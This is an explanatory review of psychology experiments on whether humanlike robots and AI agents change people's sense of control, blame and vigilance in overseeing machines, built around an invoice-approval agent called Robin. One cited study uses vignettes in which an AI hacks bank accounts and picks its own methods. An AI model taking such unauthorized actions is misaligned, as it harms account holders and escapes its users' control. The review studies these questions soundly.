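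Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what the studies asked. Students in the parts depot rated how far it had been their job to do the task well, after receiving a mix of good and bad scores. Players of the sound game rated how far a definite failure had been their fault. A person working with a humanlike partner could easily feel less ownership of the task and also be reluctant to blame the partner for a mistake. When Hinds and colleagues asked about blame, the robot's appearance made no significant difference, and Matsui and Koike found no significant difference in the responsibility people assigned to the agent.

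Culture is another possible reason. Kawai and colleagues point out that Japanese people tend to attribute failures to themselves, and the participants in both their study and Matsui and Koike's were Japanese. But a general habit of self-blame would raise people's ratings of their own responsibility with every partner, so it can't by itself explain why the order of the humanlike and mechanical partners reversed.

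The agent with no visible form is the closest match to the plain invoice tool. People who played with it rated their own responsibility at 44, and those who saw the humanlike agent rated theirs at 46. Adding a human figure to the voice and subtitles therefore made almost no difference. The robot-like figure stood out, and a mechanical appearance is also a design choice that may have its own effects.

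Matsui and Koike also tried to connect responsibility with mind perception, but their scales mixed agency with experience. Their agency questions included fear and pleasure, which Gray, Gray and Wegner had classed as experience, and their experience questions included memory and moral behaviour, which belong with agency. They also based their correlations on the average scores of only five agents. The study therefore gives some evidence about the effects of appearance, but very little about whether a perceived mind explains them.

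Jia, Wu and Sundar, in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, gave 31 students a phone app for a treasure hunt and introduced it as an intelligent teammate. At the end, they told each student, regardless of performance, that they had come either first or 68th out of 74. The ranking did not significantly change how much students attributed the outcome to themselves or to the app, although more sociable students thought the app had acted more deliberately. The group was small, and nobody used the app without the "teammate" introduction. The researchers measured what students attributed to themselves by asking whether they had felt in control of the game, which is a question about the sense of agency.

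### Two ways to measure a feeling of control

Psychologists measure the sense of agency directly by asking people to rate it. A participant acts, sees the result and answers a question such as "How much control did you feel over the outcome?" The answer is easy to interpret, but because participants give it afterwards, they may report a theory about what happened rather than what they felt as they acted.

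The indirect method uses errors in judging time. When people press a key and hear a tone a quarter of a second later, they tend to judge the press and the tone as closer together than they were, and more so when they caused the tone by a voluntary action. Researchers call this intentional binding, or temporal binding, and treat a stronger effect as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Participants don't need to judge how much control they had, so they have less opportunity to give the answer that seems expected.

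Roselli and colleagues used a clock to measure people's sense of agency. A hand went round a dial on the screen once every 2.56 seconds, and participants reported where it had been when they, or the humanoid robot iCub, pressed a key. In blocks of trials where nothing followed the press, people placed the press about 65 milliseconds too early on average. In blocks where a tone followed, they placed it only about 50 milliseconds too early. The measure is this shift of about 15 milliseconds towards the tone.

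In *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors*, Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues asked participants to hold down a key for as long as the gap between an action and a tone had seemed to last. They divided this reproduced time by the real time, so a result below 1 means the gap felt shorter than it was.

### A toy robot, a person and an air pump

In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues adapted a balloon game that Beyer's group had used with human partners. Participants lost some points if they stopped the balloon and more if it burst. Thirty people played opposite Cozmo, a small wheeled toy robot, and each player had a cube to tap. In some blocks Cozmo moved away from its cube and went to sleep. In others it woke up, took its position and could also stop the balloon.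 If it did, the participant lost nothing.

Like Beyer's group, the researchers compared only rounds in which the participant had stopped the balloon. On an eight-point scale, people rated their control over the result at 6.50 when they played alone and 6.23 when Cozmo could have acted. They lost slightly fewer points in the shared rounds, so a worse result can't explain the lower rating. *Reduced Sense of Agency in Human-Robot interaction*, by Ciardo, De Tommaso and colleagues, had reported nearly the same drop, from 6.47 to 6.21, in an earlier pilot with 18 people.

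To test whether people feel less control whenever something else might end the round, the researchers replaced Cozmo with two air pumps and recruited another 30 people. The new pump always worked, while the old one sometimes broke down, which stopped the balloon without penalizing the participant. Participants rated their control at 5.82 with the new pump and 5.72 with the old one, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the final experiment, 26 people played with Cozmo on one day and with a human partner on another. Across both partners, ratings fell from 6.58 when participants played alone to 6.28 in shared rounds, and the drop was similar with the robot and the person.

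Ciardo and colleagues conclude that people feel less control when they see the other party as an agent with intentions. The evidence for a difference between Cozmo and the pump is weaker than the separate results suggest. Ratings of control fell by 0.27 points with Cozmo and by 0.10 with the old pump, in different groups of people, and the researchers did not report testing whether one fall was larger than the other. Their estimates are uncertain enough that a difference of that size could be chance. They also note that calling one pump faulty may have made the whole set-up seem unreliable, since ratings were lower with both pumps than in the other two experiments.

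The contrast, if real, is between an agent and a device, not between a humanlike robot and a plain one. The pump had no face, but it also couldn't act, only break. Cozmo could act, but it looks like a small vehicle with a lifting arm and a display for facial expressions. Participants' sense of control fell about as much beside this toy as beside another person, which suggests that a machine doesn't need a human body to produce the effect. After the final experiment, participants rated how humanlike, lively and intelligent Cozmo seemed, and none of these ratings predicted how much control they had felt beside it. With 26 people, though, only a fairly strong relation would have shown up.

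To isolate the effect of humanlike design, an experimenter would need two robots that can both stop the balloon and differ only in appearance. Ciardo and colleagues recommend systematically varying the robot's appearance in future studies. Until someone does, their results support a more general worry about machines that can act, whether or not they look humanlike.

### Feeling part of a robot's action

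In the balloon game, people rated their own actions while a robot stood by. In other experiments, the robot acts, or the person and robot act together, and attributing intentions to the robot seems to extend people's sense of agency instead of reducing it.

Roselli and colleagues found that participants had a vicarious sense of agency over key presses made by the robot iCub, and that it was stronger in people who readily attribute intentions to robots. The 15-millisecond shift was an average over the participants' own presses and the robot's, and it did not differ significantly between the two. The experiment had no plain robot for comparison, so it can't show that iCub's human shape caused the effect.

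Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024), in *When performing actions with robots, attribution of intentionality*, presented the same robot, iCub, as either an intentional agent or a mechanical artefact. People experienced a sense of joint agency, meaning a feeling of control that comes from acting with somebody else, only when iCub was presented as an intentional agent. Recordings of brain activity suggested that, in this condition, people predicted the sensory results of the robot's actions about as accurately as those of their own.

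This can also happen with a robot that isn't humanoid. Pascolini and colleagues had people either play a social game with Cozmo or interact with it as a mechanical object. Those who had played the game later underestimated the delay between Cozmo's key press and the tone, and the effect was weaker among those who had treated it as a machine. As in the study by Navare and colleagues, only people's view of the robot changed, not its appearance, so both experiments test anthropomorphism rather than anthropomorphic design. They suggest that an introduction or a few minutes of play can make a difference, so a company's training session might influence how staff see Robin as much as Robin's portrait does.

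The reduced sense of control beside Cozmo and the sense of shared agency with iCub concern different actions, so they need not contradict each other. People may feel a little less in charge of their own key press because a robot could have acted, and also feel slightly involved when the robot presses a key. In the invoice case, the manager could feel less in control of clicking "approve" and more involved in Robin's matching of the 14 lines. Nobody has measured the combined effect of the two feelings.

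How much control people appear to feel can also depend on how it is measured. In two online experiments, Le et al. (2026) had people share a task with a virtual agent that could have acted. As with Cozmo, participants rated their control lower than when they worked alone. But they also judged their actions and the results to be closer together in time, which researchers normally read as a stronger sense of agency. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* reports that the agent was named Bobby, but the experiments compared working with it to working alone, not to working with an unnamed program.

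These opposite results make it risky to treat "the sense of agency" as a single quantity. The clock and the reproduced delays may mainly measure how strongly people connect an action with its effect. People could attend more closely to that connection when a rival might act first. The ratings probably depend more on what people believe about the situation. They are the better guide to responsibility, because responsibility is also a judgment people make about themselves.

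### From a button press to an approval

The participants who played beside Cozmo still felt largely in control. Their average rating fell by about 0.3 points on an eight-point scale but stayed above 6. Ciardo and colleagues think that a weaker sense of agency contributes to diffusion of responsibility, and they warn that people may be slow to act in an emergency if a robot is present. But they asked participants how much control they felt over the number of points lost, not how responsible they felt, and the two feelings can differ.

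An approval gate would be more like the balloon game if the invoice software had an automatic fraud filter that could block a payment by itself. The manager would then be in much the same position as a player with an active Cozmo beside the screen.

The timing also differs. In the laboratory, the result follows within seconds, and the measured distortions last for hundredths of a second. A manager may learn weeks later that a payment went to a fraudster, and by then there will be records, an angry supplier and perhaps an auditor. The manager's feelings about the click will then depend more on those than on the sensation of pressing a button.

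It is also unclear how much of the work with robots applies to software. Roselli and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people showed vicarious agency when Cozmo physically pressed a key, but not when it produced the same result by a digital command. They suggest that people represent another agent's movement with the system they use to plan their own, and a digital command involves no movement. Robin never physically moves anything either. Le and colleagues found lower control ratings with a virtual partner, which suggests that this effect does not depend on a body, but a feeling of sharing in the machine's actions may.

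Perhaps the largest difference is that failures of oversight are usually failures to act. The manager who misses the changed account number approves the false payment with the same click as any other. In the balloon game, the nearest equivalent is a round in which nobody tapped a cube and the balloon burst. Ciardo and colleagues analysed those rounds separately and found no significant difference in people's ratings of control between playing alone, with Cozmo or with another person. Such rounds were fairly rare, so the analysis could have missed a small effect.

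## How outside observers divide blame between people and machines

When a false payment goes out, the finance manager will form a view of whose fault it was, and so will the director, the unpaid supplier and possibly a jury. These outside observers mostly know the event from somebody's account of it. Psychologists imitate their position with vignettes, short stories about a harm that participants read before rating how much blame each party deserves. For example, Schoenherr and Thomson (2024), in *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, gave university students stories about failed automation to learn how an outsider such as an auditor assigns responsibility.

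Vignettes let researchers change a single word in a story and show both versions to hundreds of people online. But someone reading about a false invoice has no backlog of work, nothing to lose and no need to look for the error, because the story points it out. The ratings measure how people assign blame, which matters for reputations and verdicts, but they are poor evidence of how carefully an operator would check a machine's work.

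Several of these studies use the Path Model of Blame, a theory by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues. According to the theory, people assign blame for an unintended harm by considering who caused it, who should have prevented it and who could have.

### An AI with a name and hobbies

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), 180 people read stories modelled on real incidents, such as photo software that tagged a user's African American friends as gorillas. They rated the AI's agency and experience, two aspects of having a mind, and divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. The AI received less than 8% on average. People who saw more agency or experience in the AI gave it more responsibility (correlations of 0.36 and 0.39) and gave the company slightly less (−0.19 and −0.23). But people who already wanted to blame the AI may have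 rated its mind more highly for that reason.

Joo therefore changed how the stories described the AI. In the second experiment, 163 people read about software that decided which medical workers got COVID-19 vaccines first, or software that censored news. The humanlike vaccine program was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog and liked coffee and *Star Wars*. Participants rated each party's fault separately. In the third experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. The humanlike version was Tony, a guitar player who "can make intentional decisions". These participants again divided 100% of the blame among the parties, which now included the team that managed the AI.

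| Party | Separate rating out of 7, plain AI | Separate rating out of 7, humanlike AI | Share of 100%, plain AI | Share of 100%, humanlike AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5 | 25.4 |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5 | 23.2 |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| Team managing the AI | not rated | not rated | 31.0 | 30.1 |

People blamed the humanlike AI more whether they divided a fixed total of blame or rated each party separately. They blamed the company less only when they divided a fixed total. When they rated each party separately, they blamed the company, the programmer and the government slightly more, although chance could explain all three increases.

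The results with Tony are also weaker than they look. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and got p-values of 0.04 for the AI and 0.045 for the company. Two-tailed tests would roughly double both, putting them above the usual 0.05 threshold. Besides giving Tony a name and a guitar, the description said the software could make intentional decisions. Readers therefore learned something about its abilities, which could justify blaming it more.

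The team managing the AI is the party in the story most relevant to human oversight, because it shared the final decision on which videos were safe for children. The team's share of the blame barely changed when the AI was called Tony.

### Dividing a hundred points

Suppose the director in the invoice case privately scores each party's fault from 0 to 10. An experimenter then asks the director to divide 100 points of blame, and the director does so in proportion to the scores.

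| Party | Score with "Invoice tool" | Points | Score with "Robin" | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Manager | 5 | 50 | 5 | 40 |
| Company that sold the software | 4 | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 10 | 100 | 12.5 | 100 |

The director thinks equally badly of the manager in both cases, but the manager's points fall from 50 to 40. The director thinks worse of the software company in the case with Robin, but the company's points stay the same. An experimenter who saw only the points would conclude that Robin had taken some of the manager's blame.

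This is unavoidable with a fixed total, because any points one party gains must come from the others. Tony received 4.4 points more than the plain AI, and the four human parties together received 4.4 points fewer. Participants could choose only which parties lost points. Converting the separate ratings into shares also produces a fall for the company. Its average rating rose from 5.63 to 6.04 when the vaccine and news programs became humanlike, but its share of all four ratings fell from 30.0% to 29.6%.

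Joo advises caution because the results depended on the method participants used to assign blame, and suggests that people who rate each party freely may find it harder to distinguish their roles. That could be true, since some people may give everyone a high rating. A sound study would still start with separate ratings on a scale that includes zero, so that total blame can grow or shrink. It would test whether participants blame the human less when only the machine's description changes. Researchers could then ask the same people to divide 100 points of blame among the parties, and report both results.

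McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024), in *Distributing blame among multiple entities when autonomous technologies cause harm*, found that people blamed the drivers of ordinary cars more than the users of self-driving ones. People also blamed manufacturers and technology executives more as the human became less involved in the harm. These results held however the researchers measured blame. But the users in those stories had done less, so readers had a good reason to excuse them.

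A fixed total is the right measure for some purposes, because juries in many negligence cases divide fault into percentages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI. At first, 36% of them assigned some of the fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. The AI's share went to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of the cases in which someone had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

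Some of the blame that observers place on Robin may therefore shift back to the manager who clicked "approve". A director might tell a colleague that Robin slipped up, but an auditor filling in a form would have no place to list Robin.

### A robot or a machine

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, avoided the fixed total by asking for separate ratings. In their first experiment, 145 people read eight short accident reports. In one, a metal rod impaled a factory worker who was repairing a conveyor belt. Half the time "an autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod, and half the time "a fabrication machine" was, with the rest of the report unchanged.

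People blamed robots 0.29 points more than machines on a seven-point scale, and also saw more agency in robots. Their blame for the manager responsible for health and safety differed by only 0.03 points between the two cases. A repeat of the study with 143 people, which left out the manager, again found more blame for robots, by 0.35 points. These participants saw almost no capacity for feeling in either robots or machines, so only perceived agency could help to explain the difference.

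In the third experiment, 282 people read about an armed military robot that fired during a raid, after which a civilian girl died. One description gave the robot more advanced sensors, better recognition of people and objects, and less human oversight. With this description, blame on the robot rose from 2.95 to 3.53. Blame on the commanding officer stayed at about 5.0, and blame on the technical operator went from 4.90 to 4.73, a difference that chance could easily explain. In both experiments that asked about humans, participants blamed them much more than the robot.

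These results are good evidence that observers can blame a machine without blaming the people in charge any less. They are less direct evidence about humanlike design, because the label "autonomous robot" describes the machine as autonomous as well as a robot, and none of the accident reports gave the machine a face or a personal name.

*Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021) reports more of a shift in blame from people to machines. Kneer and Stuart told 347 people about Jarvis, a robot that manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer despite a 20% risk of polluting the groundwater. People blamed Jarvis more when told that it had concepts of pollution and human health and could form theories about what people think. Adding something like emotions made no further difference. With the more capable versions of Jarvis, people also judged the company less reckless and seemed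 to blame the company less, although the result for blame narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

Readers may have treated the company more mildly because it chose better equipment. It is more sensible to leave fields to a robot that can internally represent a risk to health than to one that can't. Scapegoating may therefore have had little to do with the milder treatment. The robot was called Jarvis in every version, so its name can't explain the difference.

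### When both parties could be at fault

In *Hazardous machinery*, the humans were supervising or had given the orders. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which people and machines each acted independently. Across three studies with 628 people, participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, and they blamed a machine that did so about as much as a human. In the third study, the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the human.

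So observers sometimes blame one party less when they blame another more, but they do this with machines much as they do with people. A human colleague who matched an invoice badly might reduce the manager's blame as much as Robin would.

The safety manager in the factory story got no such relief from blame, perhaps because of the job's duties. If two drivers act independently, one driver's bad turn can explain the crash and so excuse the other. But a safety manager is responsible for preventing accidents with dangerous equipment, even when the equipment fails. A manager who approves payments is in a similar position, because the approval exists to catch the software's mistakes.

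People may even judge the human more severely than the machine. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes research in which almost 5,000 people considered accidents where a human and an intelligent car shared the driving and both made mistakes. Participants blamed the human more than the car.

Humanlike features don't always shift blame to the machine. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (2024) found, as its title states, that low-ranking humanlike agents are blamed less. This might apply to an "associate" like Robin.

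### Assistants that only advise

People can hold an AI responsible even when it doesn't act by itself. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. The system was either on or off, and the drive ended in either a crash or a near miss. Participants rated the driver and the AI separately, on scales from −100 to 100.

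After a crash, participants rated the driver's responsibility 28 points lower if the AI had been on than if it had been off, and the AI's responsibility 47 points higher. When the driver avoided a crash, they gave an active AI about as much responsibility for the good outcome as they gave the driver. They assigned the AI this responsibility even though they mostly described it as a tool, whether it was on or off.

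A second experiment with 194 people described a warning system without AI. Switching it on did not significantly change the ratings of either the system or the driver. The AI clearly differed from the ordinary device in that it gained responsibility and the device gained none. The difference for the drivers is less clear, because the driver's rating was still 17 points lower with the ordinary device on. That is not very far from the 28-point drop with the AI, and the two figures came from separate experiments.

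Longin and colleagues also tested a humanlike cue by having half of the AI systems give spoken instructions and half vibrate the steering wheel. They thought a voice might make the AI seem more like another agent, but it did not affect ratings of responsibility. Describing the system as AI mattered more than giving it a voice. However, participants only read that the system spoke, so hearing a real voice might have a stronger effect.

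*Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) reports mushroom studies in which participants first did some of the work themselves. In the first study, 410 people looked at 15 photographs and decided which mushrooms to pick, with advice from an AI app called Forestly. Some saw only the app's classification, while others also saw examples of similar mushrooms and which parts of the photograph had influenced the classification. Everyone then imagined that they had given a friend a mushroom on the app's recommendation and that the friend had fallen ill.

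People who had seen the explanations blamed the AI less (3.72 against 4.15 on a seven-point scale) but did not blame themselves significantly more (5.53 against 5.34). They may have blamed the AI less because odd explanations would have given them a chance to notice the error, making the AI a less convincing excuse. But in that case they should also have blamed themselves more, and the study found no clear sign of that.

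The effect on blaming the AI also did not reappear in a second study, in which 501 people played a similar game and the researchers tested three kinds of explanation separately. Blame on the AI averaged 4.72 without an explanation and between 4.53 and 4.62 with one, differences small enough to be due to chance. The first study had combined two kinds of explanation, and perhaps only the combination works, but the evidence so far is too weak to rely on explanations to change whom people blame.

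In the second study, how much participants blamed the AI was unrelated to how much they blamed themselves (a correlation of 0.01), so they were not using the app to reduce their own guilt. Participants who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more (0.63). Those who thought they could have recognized the mistake blamed themselves somewhat more. These results fit the Path Model better than a model in which people divide a fixed amount of blame among the parties.

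### The option to take control

Observers also blame people for what they could have done. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) compared fully autonomous machines with otherwise similar ones that a person could take over. Participants held the human more responsible when a manual mode existed, even if the human had no time or ability to use it.

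*The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes an experiment in which 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car, safer than human drivers, that swerved into traffic and badly hurt two people. Half of them learned that the car also had a manual mode, which the owner had chosen not to use. That group condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable than the other group did, though they still held the manufacturer more liable than the owner. The same pattern appeared in stories about a robot surgeon, an AI that read X-rays and a stock-picking program that lost all of a widow's money.

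A further experiment with 454 Americans helps to explain why. Participants read about an autonomous car that injured a child, and some learned that the AI made fewer mistakes than human drivers. When the car had a manual mode, participants saw the human as more of a cause of the accident and could more easily imagine that the human could have prevented it. Both impressions were associated with more blame for the human. This happened even when the AI was the better driver and leaving it in control was the safer choice.

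In another of the experiments, most of the 97 participants still preferred a car with a manual mode, even though it cost 10% more and the autonomous mode drove better.

Observers' judgments also depend on how much the machine decides. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used stories in which an AI hacked bank accounts to make money. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose the method, the user's rating was 50 and the AI's was 74. Letting the AI also choose its own goal made hardly any difference. Participants also saw the user as less of a cause when the story mentioned the AI's developer, even though they rated each party separately.

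An agent such as Robin, which works by itself but waits for approval, combines the two situations. Its independence should lead observers to blame the manager less, but the approve button should lead them to blame the manager more. None of these experiments varied both. The studies of manual mode are the closer match, because the manager has to approve each payment, whereas the users in the bank story had no chance to stop the hacking.

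### What the approver feels and what others think

An approval gate lets a person stop any action, so to an outsider it looks like a manual mode that was always available. A manager with 400 payments to clear before noon may have had only seconds for each, but a director who reads the log afterwards sees that the manager could have refused any of them.

If Robin's name and portrait also make the manager feel less responsible, as a humanlike robot did for students in the mock parts depot, the manager will feel that some of the responsibility lies with Robin, while the director holds the manager to account for the click. This is an inference from separate experiments, since Arnestad and colleagues did not vary how humanlike the machine was and the students had nothing to approve.

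One of the lending-team studies by Nyilasy and colleagues compares the two points of view. Its 601 participants read about the same discriminatory lending, either as outsiders or while imagining themselves as the human on the team. When the teammate was an AI, outsiders rated the human's responsibility at 64 out of 100, and those who imagined being that person rated it at 56. When the teammate was another human, the ratings were 55 and 45. Outsiders assigned more responsibility in both cases, but the gap was no wider with an AI. It is not yet known whether a humanlike persona would widen it.

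Such a gap could be costly for the manager. In the earlier model of the decision to check, a manager who expects to answer for half of a $1,000 loss skips a check that costs $16. But if the director would hold the manager responsible for 70% of the loss, the check is worth $21, so the manager would have been better off opening the invoice.

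## Do people catch fewer faults when the machine seems human?

Operators miss faults even in machines that have no face, voice or name, as psychologists have found in simulated cockpits. Evidence that humanlike design makes oversight worse therefore has to show that people miss more faults with a humanlike machine than with a plain one.

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges. The routine sometimes missed a malfunction, which the participants had to catch. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine was equally reliable throughout caught far fewer of these malfunctions than people whose routine kept switching between more and less reliable. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught malfunctions very well.

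In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. A finance manager works under roughly these conditions when approving payments between phone calls, using software that makes the same few mistakes every month.

People also check each other's work less. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two people inspected chemical products one after the other. When the second inspectors saw that the first inspectors made almost no errors, they checked less and less often, and they missed more defects than people who inspected alone.

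### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

To test whether the same thing happens with a robot, Cymek and colleagues had 42 students look for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except inside a small window that students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each board each student examined and for how long. About half worked alone. The others received boards that an industrial robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. Panda marked all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the session, then missed five of the 24 in the last quarter.

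People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and people teamed with Panda found 3.3. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which checks only for a drop. A two-sided test would give about 0.067, so the evidence is weaker than the published p-value suggests.

The researchers found no other significant difference between the groups. Both uncovered around 90% of each picture and spent about the same time on it, roughly 19 seconds at first and 11 by the end. People in both groups reported working hard and feeling responsible for the task. Those who worked with Panda missed more defects but did not report feeling less responsible for finding them. With only about 20 people in each group, though, the study could have missed a modest difference in the ratings.

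Cymek and colleagues suspect that participants kept moving the window as before but took in less of what it revealed. They cite research in which airline pilots looked at the display of the autopilot's current mode and failed to notice that the mode was wrong. In the earlier model of the decision to check, *d* is the chance that a check catches an error. Participants kept checking, but *d* fell from about 0.85 to 0.66. If the finance manager did the same, the log would show every invoice opened for the usual ten seconds, but the manager would miss more false account numbers.

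Cymek and colleagues interpret the result as possible social loafing, but trust could explain it just as well. After seeing 72 correct marks out of 72, a person has good reason to expect few misses, however responsible they feel. The red marks may also have drawn people's eyes away from the rest of the board. To separate these explanations, researchers could give another group the same marks and say they came from a simple scanner.

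Whatever the cause, the effect did not depend on a humanlike machine. Panda worked behind a partition and never spoke to the participants, who saw only its picture and its marks on their screens. A face or a name might have made them miss more faults, but the experiment did not test that.

### Why accepting advice is a poor measure of checking

In most experiments that vary how human a machine seems, researchers count how often people accept its advice. Suppose five of 100 invoices are false, and opening a false one reveals the problem 60% of the time. Three managers might handle the 100 invoices as follows.

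| What the manager does | Payments approved | False invoices caught | Good invoices held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens every invoice | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| Opens none and approves everything | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Opens none and rejects five at random | 95 | usually 0 | usually 5 |

An experimenter who counted only approvals would conclude that the third manager was the most careful. So besides planting faults, the experimenter has to count separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

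Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two counts in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of correct advice a person accepts, and F is the share of wrong advice they accept. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. A manager who accepts 90% of correct entries and 50% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1.28.

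Now suppose that Robin's friendly manner makes the same manager more willing to approve everything, and the two figures rise to 98% and 78%. The d′ is still 1.28, because the manager can tell right entries from wrong ones as well as before, but the manager now catches only 22% of the wrong entries instead of 50%. An experiment can therefore find no change in d′ even though a humanlike design has made people miss more faults.

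### A doctor's photograph and a soldier's face

Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, asked people without diabetes to answer 30 questions about managing the disease. Sixty of them had a smartphone app that suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on ten. Half of them saw a picture of gears beside the suggestion, and the other half saw a picture of a smiling young woman dressed as a doctor. They could accept the suggestion, reject it or first look at the other possible answers, which took 30 seconds.

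The researchers scored each choice from 1, for rejecting the suggestion at once, to 4, for accepting it at once. Among both students and people over 60, the average was about 3.0 when the app showed the gears and 3.3 when it showed the doctor. Students also said they trusted the app more with the doctor (5.40 against 4.46 out of 7), while the older group's ratings hardly changed. The score combines whether people looked at other answers with whether they accepted the suggestion, so we can't tell from it whether those who saw the doctor checked less or just disagreed less.

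The photograph made no significant difference to accuracy. People got 62% or 63% of the questions right with the gears and 65% or 66% with the doctor. They would have got 67% by accepting every suggestion, and people without the app got only about half right, so participants had little to gain by overruling it. A finance manager is in a better position to overrule the software, because last month's account number is on file to check against.

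In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), 31 people guided aircraft past a danger zone in a simulated military mission, with recommendations from six AI teammates. Three of the teammates had a human face and a recorded greeting, while the other three looked like machines and stayed silent. Participants rated the first three as more humanlike (4.76 versus 2.03 out of 7).

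People also accepted more recommendations from humanlike teammates. The odds of accepting a machine-like teammate's recommendation were 0.68 times the odds for a humanlike one. For example, if people accepted 25% of the recommendations from humanlike teammates, they would have accepted about 18% from machine-like ones. The faces were visible only before and after each mission, so a brief introduction may be enough to affect how people treat a machine's advice.

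All six teammates gave wrong advice equally often, but the analysis does not separate acceptance of good recommendations from acceptance of bad ones, so participants may have missed more errors with the humanlike teammates or just used more of their good advice. The analysis also treats responses to more than 8,000 recommendations as independent, although they came from only 31 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

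The finding about rank is weaker still. Stars on the teammates' shirts were meant to show whether they were the participant's subordinate, peer or superior, but participants did not see teammates with more stars as more like leaders. So it is doubtful that rank explains why they blamed one-star humanlike teammates less, or that an "associate" like Robin would benefit in the same way.

### Random advice about whether to fire

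Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how far people would follow a machine's random advice. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight pictures in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to launch a missile.

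In an online experiment, 423 people each worked with one of three machines. The first was an animated humanoid that gestured and reacted aloud to their choices. The second, a motionless machine with a camera, spoke the same lines. The third looked like the second but gave its verdicts as text. When the machine disagreed with them, people changed their answer in 67.9% of cases with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the text-only machine.

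Holbrook and colleagues report that humanlike interaction modestly increased trust, but the evidence is weak. Their statistical model compares people's reactions to the machine's disagreement with their reactions to its agreement. When the machine disagreed, reactions to the humanoid and the text-only machine differed by only 2.8 percentage points. With about 140 people in each group and around six disagreements per person, the margin of error is at least four points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

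The harm from following any of the machines was much larger. Participants' first answers were right 65% of the time, but after the machine disagreed, only 41% of their final answers were right. They gave up many correct judgments for random ones, even though the machine had introduced itself as fallible. They also never learned which answers were correct, so they had no easy way to find out that the machine's answers were random, whereas a finance manager eventually hears from a supplier who wasn't paid.

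Participants who thought the machine was more intelligent were more likely to change their answers. All three machines scored about 4 out of 5 for intelligence, so the plain one was at little disadvantage. An earlier laboratory experiment with 135 people produced a similar pattern. Participants changed their minds in 58% of disagreements, and it made no difference whether a life-size humanoid robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. How competent a machine seems may matter more to an overseer than how human it seems, and a plain screen showing "14 lines matched" can also seem competent.

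### Telling good advice from bad

Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) measured d′ directly in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*. Students identified 96 ships through a simulated submarine periscope, with advice from a system called SAM that was right exactly half the time. The researchers told them that SAM worked well in clear conditions and badly in fog, and showed them the right answer after each ship.

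Some students saw SAM pictured as a humanoid robot, and others saw it pictured as a camera lens. Average detection sensitivity (d′) was 3.06 with the robot and 2.87 with the lens, and the statistical evidence favoured no difference by nearly four to one. However, the students did not find the robot any more humanlike than the lens. A later group of 17 people who rated both pictures did see a clear difference. The contrast may therefore be obvious mainly to people who can compare the two, and few overseers ever see a plain version of the system they work with.

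Carter and colleagues also varied SAM's voice, which gives a better test. One version spoke in a flat tone, and another in a tone that rose and fell at random. Students rated the second voice as more humanlike, but their d′ was almost the same with both (2.16 against 2.06). Making the machine seem more human did not make people noticeably better or worse at telling its good advice from bad. It may still have made them readier to accept both kinds, as in the example with Robin. We can't rule this out, since Carter and colleagues did not separately analyse how much wrong advice people rejected.

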